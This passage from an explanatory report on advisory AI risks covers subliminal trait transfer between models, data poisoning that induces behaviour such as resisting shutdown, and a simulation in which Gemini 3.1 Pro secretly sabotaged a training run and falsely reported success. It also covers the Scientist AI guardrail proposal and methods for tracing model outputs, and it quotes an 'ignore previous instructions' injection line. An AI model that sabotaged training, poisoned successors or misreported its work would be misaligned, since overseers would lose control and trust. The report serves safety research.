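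Other evidence suggests the opposite. In the UK advice trial, education had no clear effect on how often people followed the model's advice, and experienced chatbot users followed it slightly more often. The petition studies suggest that conversations most easily move people to act on things they already favour, and many managers already want to save on staff time. Expertise reduced radiologists' errors but did not eliminate them, and users of coding agents approve commands out of habit.

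Staff also use the same system every day. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. Their sense of how competent, useful and close it was depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. Five days is still short compared with a job. It seems safe to assume only that a model's advice can influence operators. The size of that effect is unknown, so risk assessments should not use the 20 points from the example above.

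### Why an adviser ought to be followed

A high rate of following advice is not evidence of harm, because advice is useful only if it sometimes changes what people do. Much of the advice is good. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked models' answers to personal questions above the most popular human answers on Reddit, a discussion site, both overall and on effectiveness and warmth. People who ignored a model in favour of an online forum might well get worse advice.

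People's ability to tell good advice from bad matters more than how often they follow advice overall. Suppose a model gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 95 would each save the user 10 dollars and five would each cost 100 dollars. A user who follows all of it gains 950 − 500 = 450 dollars. A user who follows a random three quarters of it gains about 338 dollars on average. But a user who follows three quarters of the good advice and only one quarter of the bad gains 712.50 − 125 = 587.50 dollars, more than the user who follows everything.

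If each bad piece of advice instead costs 200 dollars, a user who follows all the model's advice loses 50 dollars and would do better to ignore it. A user who follows the advice selectively still gains 462.50 dollars.

None of the trials measured this ability directly, because none randomly assigned people to receive good or bad practical advice and then checked what they did. The ability probably varies a great deal with the question. A clerk who doubts the refund limit can check it in the handbook, but someone whose chatbot has called their partner a narcissist has no similar reference.

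## Training data that passes on a model's traits: subliminal learning

Advice that nobody follows can still have an effect if it becomes training data for a later model. This can happen by accident because, as Anthropic points out, anything people post online might end up in the public text that developers train on.

Developers also have models write training data on purpose. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate some of the data for later ones. Distillation, a common way to build a smaller or cheaper model, trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model.

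Someone who reads the training data can find a plain error, such as the shop's mistaken refund limit. Subliminal learning is harder to catch because the student model picks up a trait of the teacher model from data unrelated to that trait.

### Numbers from a model told to love owls

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. Their best-known experiment had four steps:

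1. The researchers gave a model standing instructions saying that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl instructions, on the numbers that were left. Then they asked this student about its favourite animal.

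According to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the model had before training. Cloud and colleagues also trained control students on numbers from a model without the instructions, to separate the effect of the teacher's preference from the effect of training on any numbers. In a version with a small open model, students almost never named a given animal if their teacher preferred a different one, with one or two exceptions.

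Computer code and written-out reasoning also transmitted preferences. The researchers created a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning a model to behave badly on a wide range of subjects. Students trained on its numbers became misaligned too, even though the filter had also removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from unrelated base models. If the numbers had contained a readable hint about owls, a different model should have picked it up too. The failure to transfer suggests that the signal consists of patterns that affect only a model built like the teacher.

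Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on three small open models because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the models used for the main results. They confirmed the effect but found that its size varied widely. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, the model Qwen mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers told to love those animals. Another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect for any trait.

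A simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher model's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer who screened the data this way would have found nothing.

### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher is the starting model with its weights changed by a small amount d, and J is the sensitivity of the model's outputs to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jd.

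The student begins at the starting point and learns to close this gap. If it has moved by s so far, the squared error is

½ |Jd − Js|²

At the start s is zero, and the direction that reduces the error fastest is JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. One small training step therefore moves the student by

s = η JᵀJd

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying this movement by d shows whether it goes the teacher's way:

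d · s = η |Jd|²

A square is never negative, so the first step cannot move the student away from the teacher's change. It moves the student towards that change unless Jd is zero, which would mean the change has no effect on the outputs the student imitates. The argument doesn't depend on the subject of the training data.

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and d = (1, 0), and the first weight controls how much the model favours owls. The teacher's output is higher than the starting model's by 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, so the student moves by a positive multiple of (1, 2). The dot product of (1, 2) and d is 1, which is positive, as expected.

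If η is 0.2, the student moves by (0.2, 0.4). Its output rises by 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1, which matches the teacher's, so further training would not change it. The student has acquired a fifth of the teacher's extra liking for owls. Its second weight has also changed, although the teacher's did not.

A student built on another base model has different sensitivities, say (−1, 2). The same gap of 1 would move its weights by a multiple of (−1, 2), and the product of (−1, 2) with d is −1. Its first weight probably has nothing to do with owls anyway, so there is no reason to expect the preference to carry over.

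### From one step to a whole training run

The calculation covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) explains that J changes as the student trains, so later steps could move it in a different direction.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested subliminal learning over about 300 training steps in a small network. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to imitate only those three outputs, on images of random noise. Although it never saw a digit in training, it recognised 55% of them on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

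The pull was very weak. About 78% of the steps went slightly in a direction that improved digit recognition, and the average alignment was under 0.01, where 1 would mean the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each step, digit recognition fell to chance, but the student still imitated the three outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the mechanism in the calculation causes the transfer, at least in a network this simple.

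Even when a student shares its teacher's starting point, it picks up a change in the teacher only if the outputs it imitates reflect that change. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognise both digits and clothes, then taught one copy, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. They trained an unaltered copy, the student, to imitate only the teacher's answers about digits. In a small, simple network, the student picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion. In two networks of a type designed for images, it picked up almost none.

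### Paraphrases that keep their meaning

Few developers train a model on random numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary English. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They instructed it to preserve the meaning, used a second model to score each paraphrase, and discarded any that strayed. They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

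Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

In a second test, the teachers paraphrased insults to their own favourite animal, such as sentences calling dolphins vicious bullies. The students still came to prefer that animal, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Frequent mentions of the animal do not explain this, because students of a neutral teacher that paraphrased the same insults showed no clear change. The researchers found that the dolphin-loving teacher had softened or reversed the insult in only about 0.3% of the paraphrases they kept. No person checked the full set, so small differences in tone could remain. Still, a reviewer looking for praise of dolphins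 would have found insults instead.

An advisory model that only rates other people's text could still pass on a trait through its ratings. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method called logit-linear selection, in which a model with a planted preference scores existing training examples and developers keep those that agree best with the model.

### Does the effect depend on how developers fine-tune?

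In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect comes from one popular fine-tuning method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers. LoRA instead trains two thin tables whose product is added to the original, and at rank 8 these contain only 2 × 8 × 4,000 = 64,000 numbers. A higher rank means more numbers to train.

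Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher at different ranks, always with Qwen's default standing instructions. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training, the rates were:

| Instructions during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
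| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

The preference was strong only at intermediate ranks and only when the test used the same instructions as the training. It disappeared with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning "an unstable channel for behavioral transmission".

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found that preferences passed from teacher to student only under low-rank training. They traced the effect to a steering vector, a single direction in a model's internal activity. Instructions to love an animal push the teacher's activity in that direction, and training on the teacher's numbers pushes the student's in nearly the same one. When they cancelled the push in the teacher while it was generating numbers, those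 numbers passed on almost none of the preference.

This account explains much of the variation between traits. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, pushing Qwen in the animal's direction did not change which animal it named as its favourite, and student models did not learn those preferences either. The account also explains why preferences fail to pass between unrelated models, which use different directions to represent the same animal.

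Gisler and colleagues report more worrying results, in which traits transfer through natural text even after strict filtering. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as Cloud and colleagues did for their strongest results, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. If it uses LoRA, these results could be compatible with those of Nief and colleagues, but if it adjusts all the weights, Nief and colleagues' conclusion is too broad.

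Kitkana and Arora saw subliminal learning in a network whose weights were all free to change, so the effect is not always an artifact of LoRA. For language models, though, the evidence favours a link with LoRA. The effect would still be a practical problem, because many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA. There is much less reason to think that a hidden preference would pass through scattered forum posts into a large model trained from scratch on text from millions of sources.

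### Ordinary-looking data with side effects

Some training data changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways even when an unrelated model wrote it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small sets of questions and answers that read like normal training data but produce one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or giving instructions for self-harm. Two of the four search methods came from research on subliminal learning.

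The search found 6,575 such datasets of about 150 examples each. One contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologized repeatedly when criticized.

Ye and colleagues ran the search on one small Qwen model and then trained five other models, including two from the Llama family, on the resulting datasets. Of these datasets, 72% produced their target behaviour in all five models. The share was 53% among datasets whose effect none of three AI auditors had predicted. Unlike in the number experiments, the effects probably transferred between models because any language model can learn from the meaning of questions and answers, while the numbers contained traces specific to one model.

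People found these side effects hard to foresee. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples and guessed which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, which scored that high because most datasets produced several of the behaviours. The best AI auditor scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets in the test produced. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21%, the AI auditor 57% and random guessing 12.5%.

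The number 6,575 is weak evidence of how common such data is, because the search was designed to find it. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again. But at least one case arose without a search. Ye and colleagues report that data for teaching business skills to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the deployed model less honest.

### Hidden messages and attempts to shape a successor

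Subliminal learning differs from steganography, in which a sender deliberately hides a message in something that looks harmless, for a receiver who can recover it. Subliminal learning requires no intent to send a message and no decoding. Blank and colleagues showed this by pushing a teacher model's internal activity in random, meaningless directions. Student models trained on the teacher's output learned those pushes too.

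Subliminal learning and steganography would be hard to tell apart in a dataset, but the steering comes from different sources. In subliminal learning, the training process copies whatever traits the teacher model has, while steganography would require the teacher to be pursuing an aim of its own or following an outsider's instructions.

In its April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether the model might deliberately poison its successors' training data to give them a goal of its choosing. It treated this separately from the ordinary transfer of tendencies, which it regards as well known. Anthropic reported "essentially no signs" of motives that would lead the model to make a successor both misaligned and deceptive. It added that doing so would take more data than the model could produce in a single session, so one lapse would not be enough. Anthropic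 was judging its own model, and it rated its review of training data as only a weak safeguard.

In simulations, some models have interfered with training by other means. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a model worked as a research agent on a fictional project and objected to a planned training run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the run in 11 of 20 trials, for example by replacing a file so that the training had no effect, and reported success. One other model made a hidden change once, and the remaining ten made none in 200 trials.

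Gemini altered files and settings, which requires tools that an advisory model lacks, and it did not hide anything in training examples. In 12 of the 20 trials, it wrote that the situation might be a test. Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario by looking for failures, partly with Gemini, so the rate does not predict how often this would happen in real work.

Evidence about motives is even weaker. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on descriptions of itself changed its stated preferences for how its successor should be set up. The models only chose between hypothetical options, and nobody tested whether they would act on those choices.

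None of these studies shows a model deliberately using hidden signals in data to influence a later model. But filters and human readers miss even unintended signals, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

### Keeping track of where data came from

Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. A teacher's preference for dolphins is obvious when someone asks it about animals, even if its paraphrases don't show it. As with saved notes, these records also let a developer trace everything a faulty model wrote and retrain the student without it.

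This works best for data that developers generate themselves. People who post a model's text on a forum rarely name the model, and they may have edited the text. Records also don't reveal a trait that nobody has noticed in the teacher.

### Changing the student or the training

A developer can choose a student with a different base model from the teacher's, which should block signals that depend on one model's internals, but using another version of the same model is not enough. When Blank and colleagues compared two versions of the open model OLMo 3, the direction for a trait in one version also helped to predict text that the other wrote under that trait's influence. A company that builds each model from its predecessor may therefore get little protection.

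The remedy also fails when the data's effect comes from its meaning, as most of Ye and colleagues' datasets show. Draganov and colleagues reported in 2025 that ordinary written answers could pass a preference from one base model to a different one, though according to Gisler and colleagues, some associations with that preference had survived the filter.

Full fine-tuning is another option, given Nief and colleagues' results, but it requires far more computing resources than LoRA. Liminal training, a proposed method, keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training and gradually relaxes this constraint. Its inventors reported success with small language models. In Kitkana and Arora's digit network, however, it lowered the student's accuracy on digits only from 55% to 49%, because the student picked up the trait as the constraint relaxed. Removing the part of each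 training step that pushes the student towards the trait worked much better, but developers can do this only if they already know which trait to remove.

### Testing the student

A developer can also test the finished student for traits, however it acquired them. The test should use the same standing instructions as the training. In Nief and colleagues' experiment, a tester who left out the instructions would have seen wolves in 12.9% of answers and might have concluded that little was wrong, while users of the model with its default instructions would have seen them in 50.4%.

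Testing a student for traits beyond the teacher's known ones also helps. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students trained on number sequences often become more likely to express traits related to the teacher's. The tester can compare the student with a second one trained in the same way on data from a neutral teacher.

Other methods are meant to find traits that nobody thought to ask about. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies acquired traits from changes in the student's weights, without the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* instead uses the data to search for a written description of the trait behind it. In these experiments, researchers knew the correct answer because they had planted the traits, but a developer checking a new model would not know it.

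Rare behaviour is the hardest to find. If a trait shows up in one of every 1,000 relevant replies, a test with 1,000 relevant questions has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. A model that answers a million such questions a day would show it about 1,000 times daily.

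## Scientist AI: training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

The Scientist AI proposal is to train a model that never acquires goals, whereas testing a finished model can only find traits that training has already produced. Bengio and colleagues first described it in 2025 as a system that explains observations and answers questions. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to work out how probable an answer is. Scientists could use the system for research, and developers could use it to check the actions of AI agents. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, it could describe a world on which it had no influence, much like the counterfactual oracle.

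The 2025 paper contains no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026, revised July 2026) supplied the mathematics for the central component, the Predictor, which takes a question and returns a probability.

In the Scientist AI proposal, the danger in current models comes from two stages of training. A model that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Training on people's approval then rewards answers for their effect on those people. The Predictor's training is meant to avoid both problems.

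### Recording who said what

The first stage turns source material into statements that are either true or false. Most text becomes a record that someone said something. If a web page says that the Earth is flat, the record is that this claim appeared on that page on a certain date. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of executed programs count as facts.

Because the two kinds of record have different syntax, a user can ask whether a claim is true rather than what a person would say about it.

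### Training towards the posterior

The second stage trains the Predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would give a statement after considering all the records. In symbols, this is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where y is the statement, x is the context of the question and Dₙ is the set of n records. P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any records, which favours theories with short descriptions.

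Suppose ten forum posts recommend a package called quick-refunds, and a user asks whether it exists. Say the prior chance is 50%, and such a post is three times as likely if the package exists as if it doesn't. One post raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Ten independent posts raise them to 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But if nine of the posts copied the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1. A model that imitates forum posts might recommend the package whether the posts were independent or copied.

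A second component, the Explainer, proposes explanations in ordinary language, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. When a record contains someone's claim that X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its explanations. This gives the Predictor practice at judging whether claims are true, even in subjects such as history, where the records contain little except claims.

The proposal calls an answer honest if no preference about outcomes influences it. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. It can still be wrong if its data or computing power is inadequate. The 2026 paper argues only that, with enough training, the Predictor will rarely be confident where the posterior is uncertain.

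### Ignoring what predictions bring about

Training is consequence-invariant if no update depends on the effects of people using the Predictor's answers. This condition also covers the choice between saved versions of the model. A developer violates it by keeping the version whose published forecasts came true most often, because some of those forecasts may have come true by influencing people.

The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but training rewards it for matching the posterior, whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Bengio contrasted this with an oracle whose training rewards the accuracy of all its future answers. Such an oracle might give a false answer now to make the world easier to predict later.

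Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, based on swapping possible futures that the past and the prior do not distinguish. In their example, a marker starts at zero on a line and moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor forecasts a chance between 25% and 75% that the next step is to the right, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor with a goal could therefore steer the marker to position 5 by forecasting that a step to the right is more likely whenever the marker is left of 5.

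A consequence-invariant predictor must treat left and right as mirror images. If it pushes the marker right at position 3, it must push it equally hard to the left at position −3, so it cannot steer the marker to 5 from both places. It could still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image, so the condition does not rule out all steering.

### Deciding whether to release an answer

In the third stage, ordinary software called the scaffold decides what to release. If a forecast will influence its own outcome, the scaffold looks for one that remains correct after publication, such as 10%, 60% or 90% in the earlier bank example. A written rule could choose 10%, because that forecast makes a run least likely. The scaffold still has to choose between these futures, but people can inspect the rule it uses.

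The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Developers specify a harmful event H, and the Predictor estimates its probability p both if the system releases the answer and if it releases nothing. The guardrail compares the two estimates on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold α.

### Why a dangerous Predictor should be rare

A partly trained Predictor makes errors, and those errors might happen to let serious harm through. The safety argument concerns harms that need many such errors. One example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to approve damaging replies again and again before many healthy users became seriously ill. In outline, the argument runs:

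1. Harm of this kind requires many errors that all favour the same outcome.
2. Before training, very few Predictors with a given overall error have that pattern.
3. Training contains no signal that favours the pattern, so it should not make the pattern much more common.
4. Training is therefore very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

The theorem puts this as a bound that holds at every step of training:

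probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose randomly initialised Predictors are grouped so that those in each group have about the same error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. With the same R, if C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which would rule nothing out.

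The proof is a few lines of algebra and assumes that some finite C exists. The claim that C and R are small rests on informal arguments, and nobody can calculate either number in practice. Researchers could refute a proposed value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but a failed search would not confirm that value.

Bengio and colleagues imagine 100 users who each have 100 critical exchanges with the chatbot. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the chance of a Predictor making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They note that the theorem does not assume independence, and independence is doubtful here. A Predictor that wrongly rates flattery of distressed users as harmless could make thousands of these errors for that one reason. They acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if harmful errors barely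 affect the training loss.

The definition of "dangerous" also limits the result. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H, calculated under the posterior, by more than a set amount. A Predictor that misses a hazard can therefore count as safe if the records contain no evidence of that hazard.

A further assumption is that a guardrail based on the exact posterior would be good enough over a whole deployment. Many released answers could each carry a risk below α and still add up to a large risk. The paper suggests giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leaves the details to later work.

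### What the proposal leaves open

Much of the design is a list of requirements. There is no finished algorithm for turning text into records. The paper only sketches a training objective that separates explaining the past from predicting the future, and it does not prove that this objective meets the formal definition of consequence-invariance.

The guarantees also require training a model from scratch. Before the paper came out, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the plan was to build a rough early version, test the method on small models and fine-tune existing ones. Fine-tuning might make an existing model more honest, but the theorem would not apply to that model.

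The safety argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, malicious questions, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, calls the result "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

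### A script that deletes old records

Suppose the shop's manager asks for a script that deletes refund records more than seven years old, and intends to run it. The Predictor only returns probabilities, so the scaffold uses an ordinary language model to draft the script. The Predictor then estimates how likely the draft is to work and how likely it is to delete records the shop needs. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a similar check for a software patch that might repair a flaw but interrupt an essential service.

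Say the Predictor puts the risk of losing needed records at 2% if the manager gets the script, and at 0.5% if the manager gets nothing and deletes the records by hand. The difference in log-odds is

ln(0.02 / 0.98) − ln(0.005 / 0.995) ≈ 1.40

With α set to 1, the guardrail withholds the script. The decision may change with what the Predictor can tell about the consumer:

| Information about the manager | Risk if released | Difference in log-odds | Decision |
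|---|---|---|---|
| Will run the script on the only copy | 2.0% | 1.40 | Withhold |
| Will try it on a spare copy first | 0.6% | 0.18 | Release |
| Either is equally likely | 1.3% | 0.96 | Release |

In the last case, the script still goes to a manager who runs it on the only copy. The Predictor's estimate is reasonable given the information it has, but the scaffold's input doesn't include how the manager will use the answer.

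The log-odds scale can also count a tiny increase in a rare risk as larger than a big increase in a common one. With α at 1, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised a risk from one in a million to three in a million, a log-odds difference of about 1.10. It would release one that raised a risk from 50% to 70%, a difference of 0.85. This suits disasters that are normally very unlikely, but it is too lenient where harm is already common.

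If the safety argument holds, the manager has good reason to think that the Predictor did not approve the script to further some goal of its own. But the script could still be wrong. For example, it might delete the wrong records by reading 03/04 as 3 April when the shop's system uses it for 4 March, and the Predictor might have no record of the shop's date format.

The language model that wrote the draft is a separate worry, because it may have aims of its own or follow an outsider's instructions. The proposal would partly protect the Predictor itself from such instructions. If a web page includes the line "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor receives it as a record that the page contained those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to help against prompt injection, but they leave the question to future work.

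### Does acting on an answer create an agent?

After Bengio and colleagues posted the 2025 paper on LessWrong, a commenter objected that the system becomes an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice. Another replied that agents are worrying because they choose outputs to cause particular results, which is close to Kenton and colleagues' test for agents. Setting aside self-fulfilling forecasts, the second commenter said that an oracle's answer depends on what is true, whatever people plan to do with it.

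The reply is right about the Predictor, but it may not hold for the whole system. If the scaffold collects 1,000 draft scripts and releases the one most likely to achieve the manager's goal, the system selects its output for the effect it will have. A commenter in the same discussion gave the example of someone who asks an oracle what code to put in a robot and then installs it. The post acknowledges that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and feeding back the results.

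Bengio now plans to build such an agent deliberately, though the June paper's theorem does not cover it. The agent would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

### A guardrail with the same blind spots

The network that answers a question also estimates the harm from answering it. If it has learned the wrong date format, that error may lead it to overestimate the script's chance of working and underestimate the damage, so the harm estimate adds little as a check on the answer.

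To address this, the proposal relies mainly on training that penalises errors in harm estimates, and on developers including enough questions about harm in that training. Uncertainty should also make the guardrail more cautious. In the interview, Bengio added that the system could estimate how reliable its own answers are and reject questions when that estimate is low. This would catch the date problem only if the Predictor had some indication that the format was in doubt.

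Picking the best-looking of 1,000 drafts favours those whose risks the Predictor has underestimated, as with advertisements that have to pass an automated check. Bengio accepts that an agent trained separately from the guardrail could learn to find questions the guardrail gets wrong. He proposes training the two together so that the agent avoids areas where the guardrail is unreliable.

Lu and Bengio add independent checks around the Predictor, including ordinary software controls, separate verifiers and monitoring that the agent cannot alter. For the shop, the most useful check might be a trial run on a copy of the records, which would reveal the deleted dates without relying on the Predictor.

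### Retraining on a changed world

Each training run uses a fixed set of records, but the records for the next run come from a world that earlier answers have changed. Suppose the first version's published warning about a bank causes depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank collapses. The second version's records will contain a warning followed by a collapse, so the warning may look like an excellent forecast.

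The design addresses this reasonably well by treating a published forecast as an intervention. The second version can then learn that warnings cause bank runs, but its training does not reward it for causing one. This works only if the records show which forecasts people saw. Unlabeled text that earlier versions helped produce may also enter the new records, and the paper does not discuss whether hidden traits could pass between versions this way.

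Developers are harder to isolate from the consequences of deployment than the training run is. Bengio and colleagues exclude any process in which the results of deployment influence the selection of future Predictors. But a company whose customers dislike gloomy forecasts has a reason to change the records or the prior before it trains the next version. After several versions, it could have a Predictor selected for its effect on customers, even though each training run followed the rules. An auditor would have to examine why the company made each change, as well as the training code.

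## How to find these routes in a particular system

The Scientist AI guardrail could judge the shop's deletion script well only if it had information about how the manager would use the script. Anyone who runs an advisory model needs similar information about everything that receives the model's replies, and a tester can collect most of it without understanding how the model works.

Suppose a furniture maker uses an advisory model to help its staff buy materials. An employee asks where to buy oak boards, software adds relevant emails and price lists to the model's input, and the model recommends a supplier and a price. The model has no tools. Its replies appear in a chat window and are saved in a memory store. If a reply contains the words "order now", a rule opens a ticket and emails the supplier to reserve stock. Every night a script copies the recommended prices into a budget spreadsheet,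 and once a month the software exports all conversations to the developer for training.

### Listing the consumers

The tester starts with a table of everything that acts on a reply without a person:

| Consumer | What it does | How soon | Can someone undo it? | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Formats the reply and loads any images | Under a second | No, once it has requested an image | The reply, but not the image requests |
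| Ticket rule | Opens a ticket and emails the supplier | Seconds | The ticket, but not the email | The ticket number |
| Spreadsheet script | Updates the budget | Overnight | Yes, from a backup | Only the latest price |
| Memory store | Saves the reply and loads it into later sessions | From the next session | Partly, because earlier answers may have used the note | The note, but not which answers used it |
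| Training export | Sends conversations to the developer | Up to a month, and longer for a new model | Only before training starts | The file's name and date |

The employee is a consumer too, but does nothing automatically. Testing should probably start with the ticket rule because it acts within seconds and nobody can unsend the email. The last column also shows that the spreadsheet overwrites old prices, so if the company overspends in March, nobody can find out which reply caused it.

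*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes counting how many later changes each error by an AI agent causes, and how many of those changes are irreversible. The paper presents a framework but no measurements. A company could make the same counts for a model that only gives advice if it kept detailed enough logs.

### Following a reply through the code

To check the table, the tester can trace the data flow from the line of code that receives the reply to whatever acts on it. Established tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep do this automatically for ordinary programs. But *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can't follow data through a call to a language model, because no code describes how the model turns its input into a reply.

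One remedy is to start a new trace at every model reply. *TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, describes a tool that recognises 97 common interfaces for calling a model and 236 functions that could do damage, for example by running a command or changing a file. The tool found 27 of 35 known flaws. In a scan of 4,772 public projects, it reported 101 paths from a reply to such a function, in 75 projects, and 74 of those paths led to running code or commands. Developers had confirmed seven of the reported flaws when the study came out.

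The tool missed eight of the 35 known flaws, so an empty report doesn't show that a system has no such paths. It also discards paths where an outsider cannot influence the prompt, because it looks for attacks. The furniture maker should keep those paths in its list, since a price the model got wrong reaches the spreadsheet the same way as one an outsider planted.

Replies that contain code deserve the most attention. Xu and colleagues had reviewers judge whether an outsider's text could pass through a model and reach a risky function. The reviewers judged that it could in 52 of the 61 cases where the model used the text to write code, and in none of the 11 where the model summarised it.

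Tracing ends where the code does. It can show that the rule sends an email, but not what the supplier's software does with it.

### Marker strings

A marker is a harmless string that appears nowhere else, such as "zq7k41xd". The tester replaces the model's answer with a fixed reply containing the marker, then searches the company's files, databases and logs for it. Eight random letters and digits give about 2.8 trillion possible markers, so each test reply can have its own, and a chance match is very unlikely.

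Each consumer may need a different kind of marker. For the chat window, the tester can put the marker in the address of an image on a server they control. If the marker appears in the server's log, the window loads images automatically, as in EchoLeak. The spreadsheet script copies only prices, so an unusual price such as $4,317.29 is a better marker there.

The search can also find consumers that are missing from the table. Suppose the marker appears in a weekly email that a former employee set up to send department heads the latest recommendations. The tester can then add the email to the table, even though no current employee remembered it.

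But a marker is likely to survive only if the model copies the text containing it. Xu and colleagues distinguish five levels, in which a model copies the words of a piece of its input, rewords them, summarises them, reduces them to a signal such as a rating, or leaves no trace of them. The ticket rule reduces a whole reply to a yes or no, so the ticket contains no marker even though the reply caused it.

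### Comparing an answer with a blank

A tester can use paired runs to detect a reply's effect even when none of its words remain. The tester sets up two identical copies of the system and gives both the same request, but replaces the reply with a blank in one of them. This applies the earlier definition of an effect.

Suppose the tester runs 200 pairs. The system opens a ticket in 31 of the runs with an answer and in 3 of the runs with a blank. The answers raise the ticket rate by 28 in 200, or 14 percentage points. The three tickets after a blank might come from a separate rule that reports missing replies, and the tester should add that rule to the table too.

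Some pairs should have the same answer in both copies. If the copies still differ in 2% of those pairs, because of timing or some other accident, a 2% difference between answers and blanks means little.

The tester has to replace the reply with a blank before the software sends it to the chat window, the script or anything else that uses it. If the tester blanks only the chat window, the script still passes the price to the budget, so the comparison shows no effect on spending.

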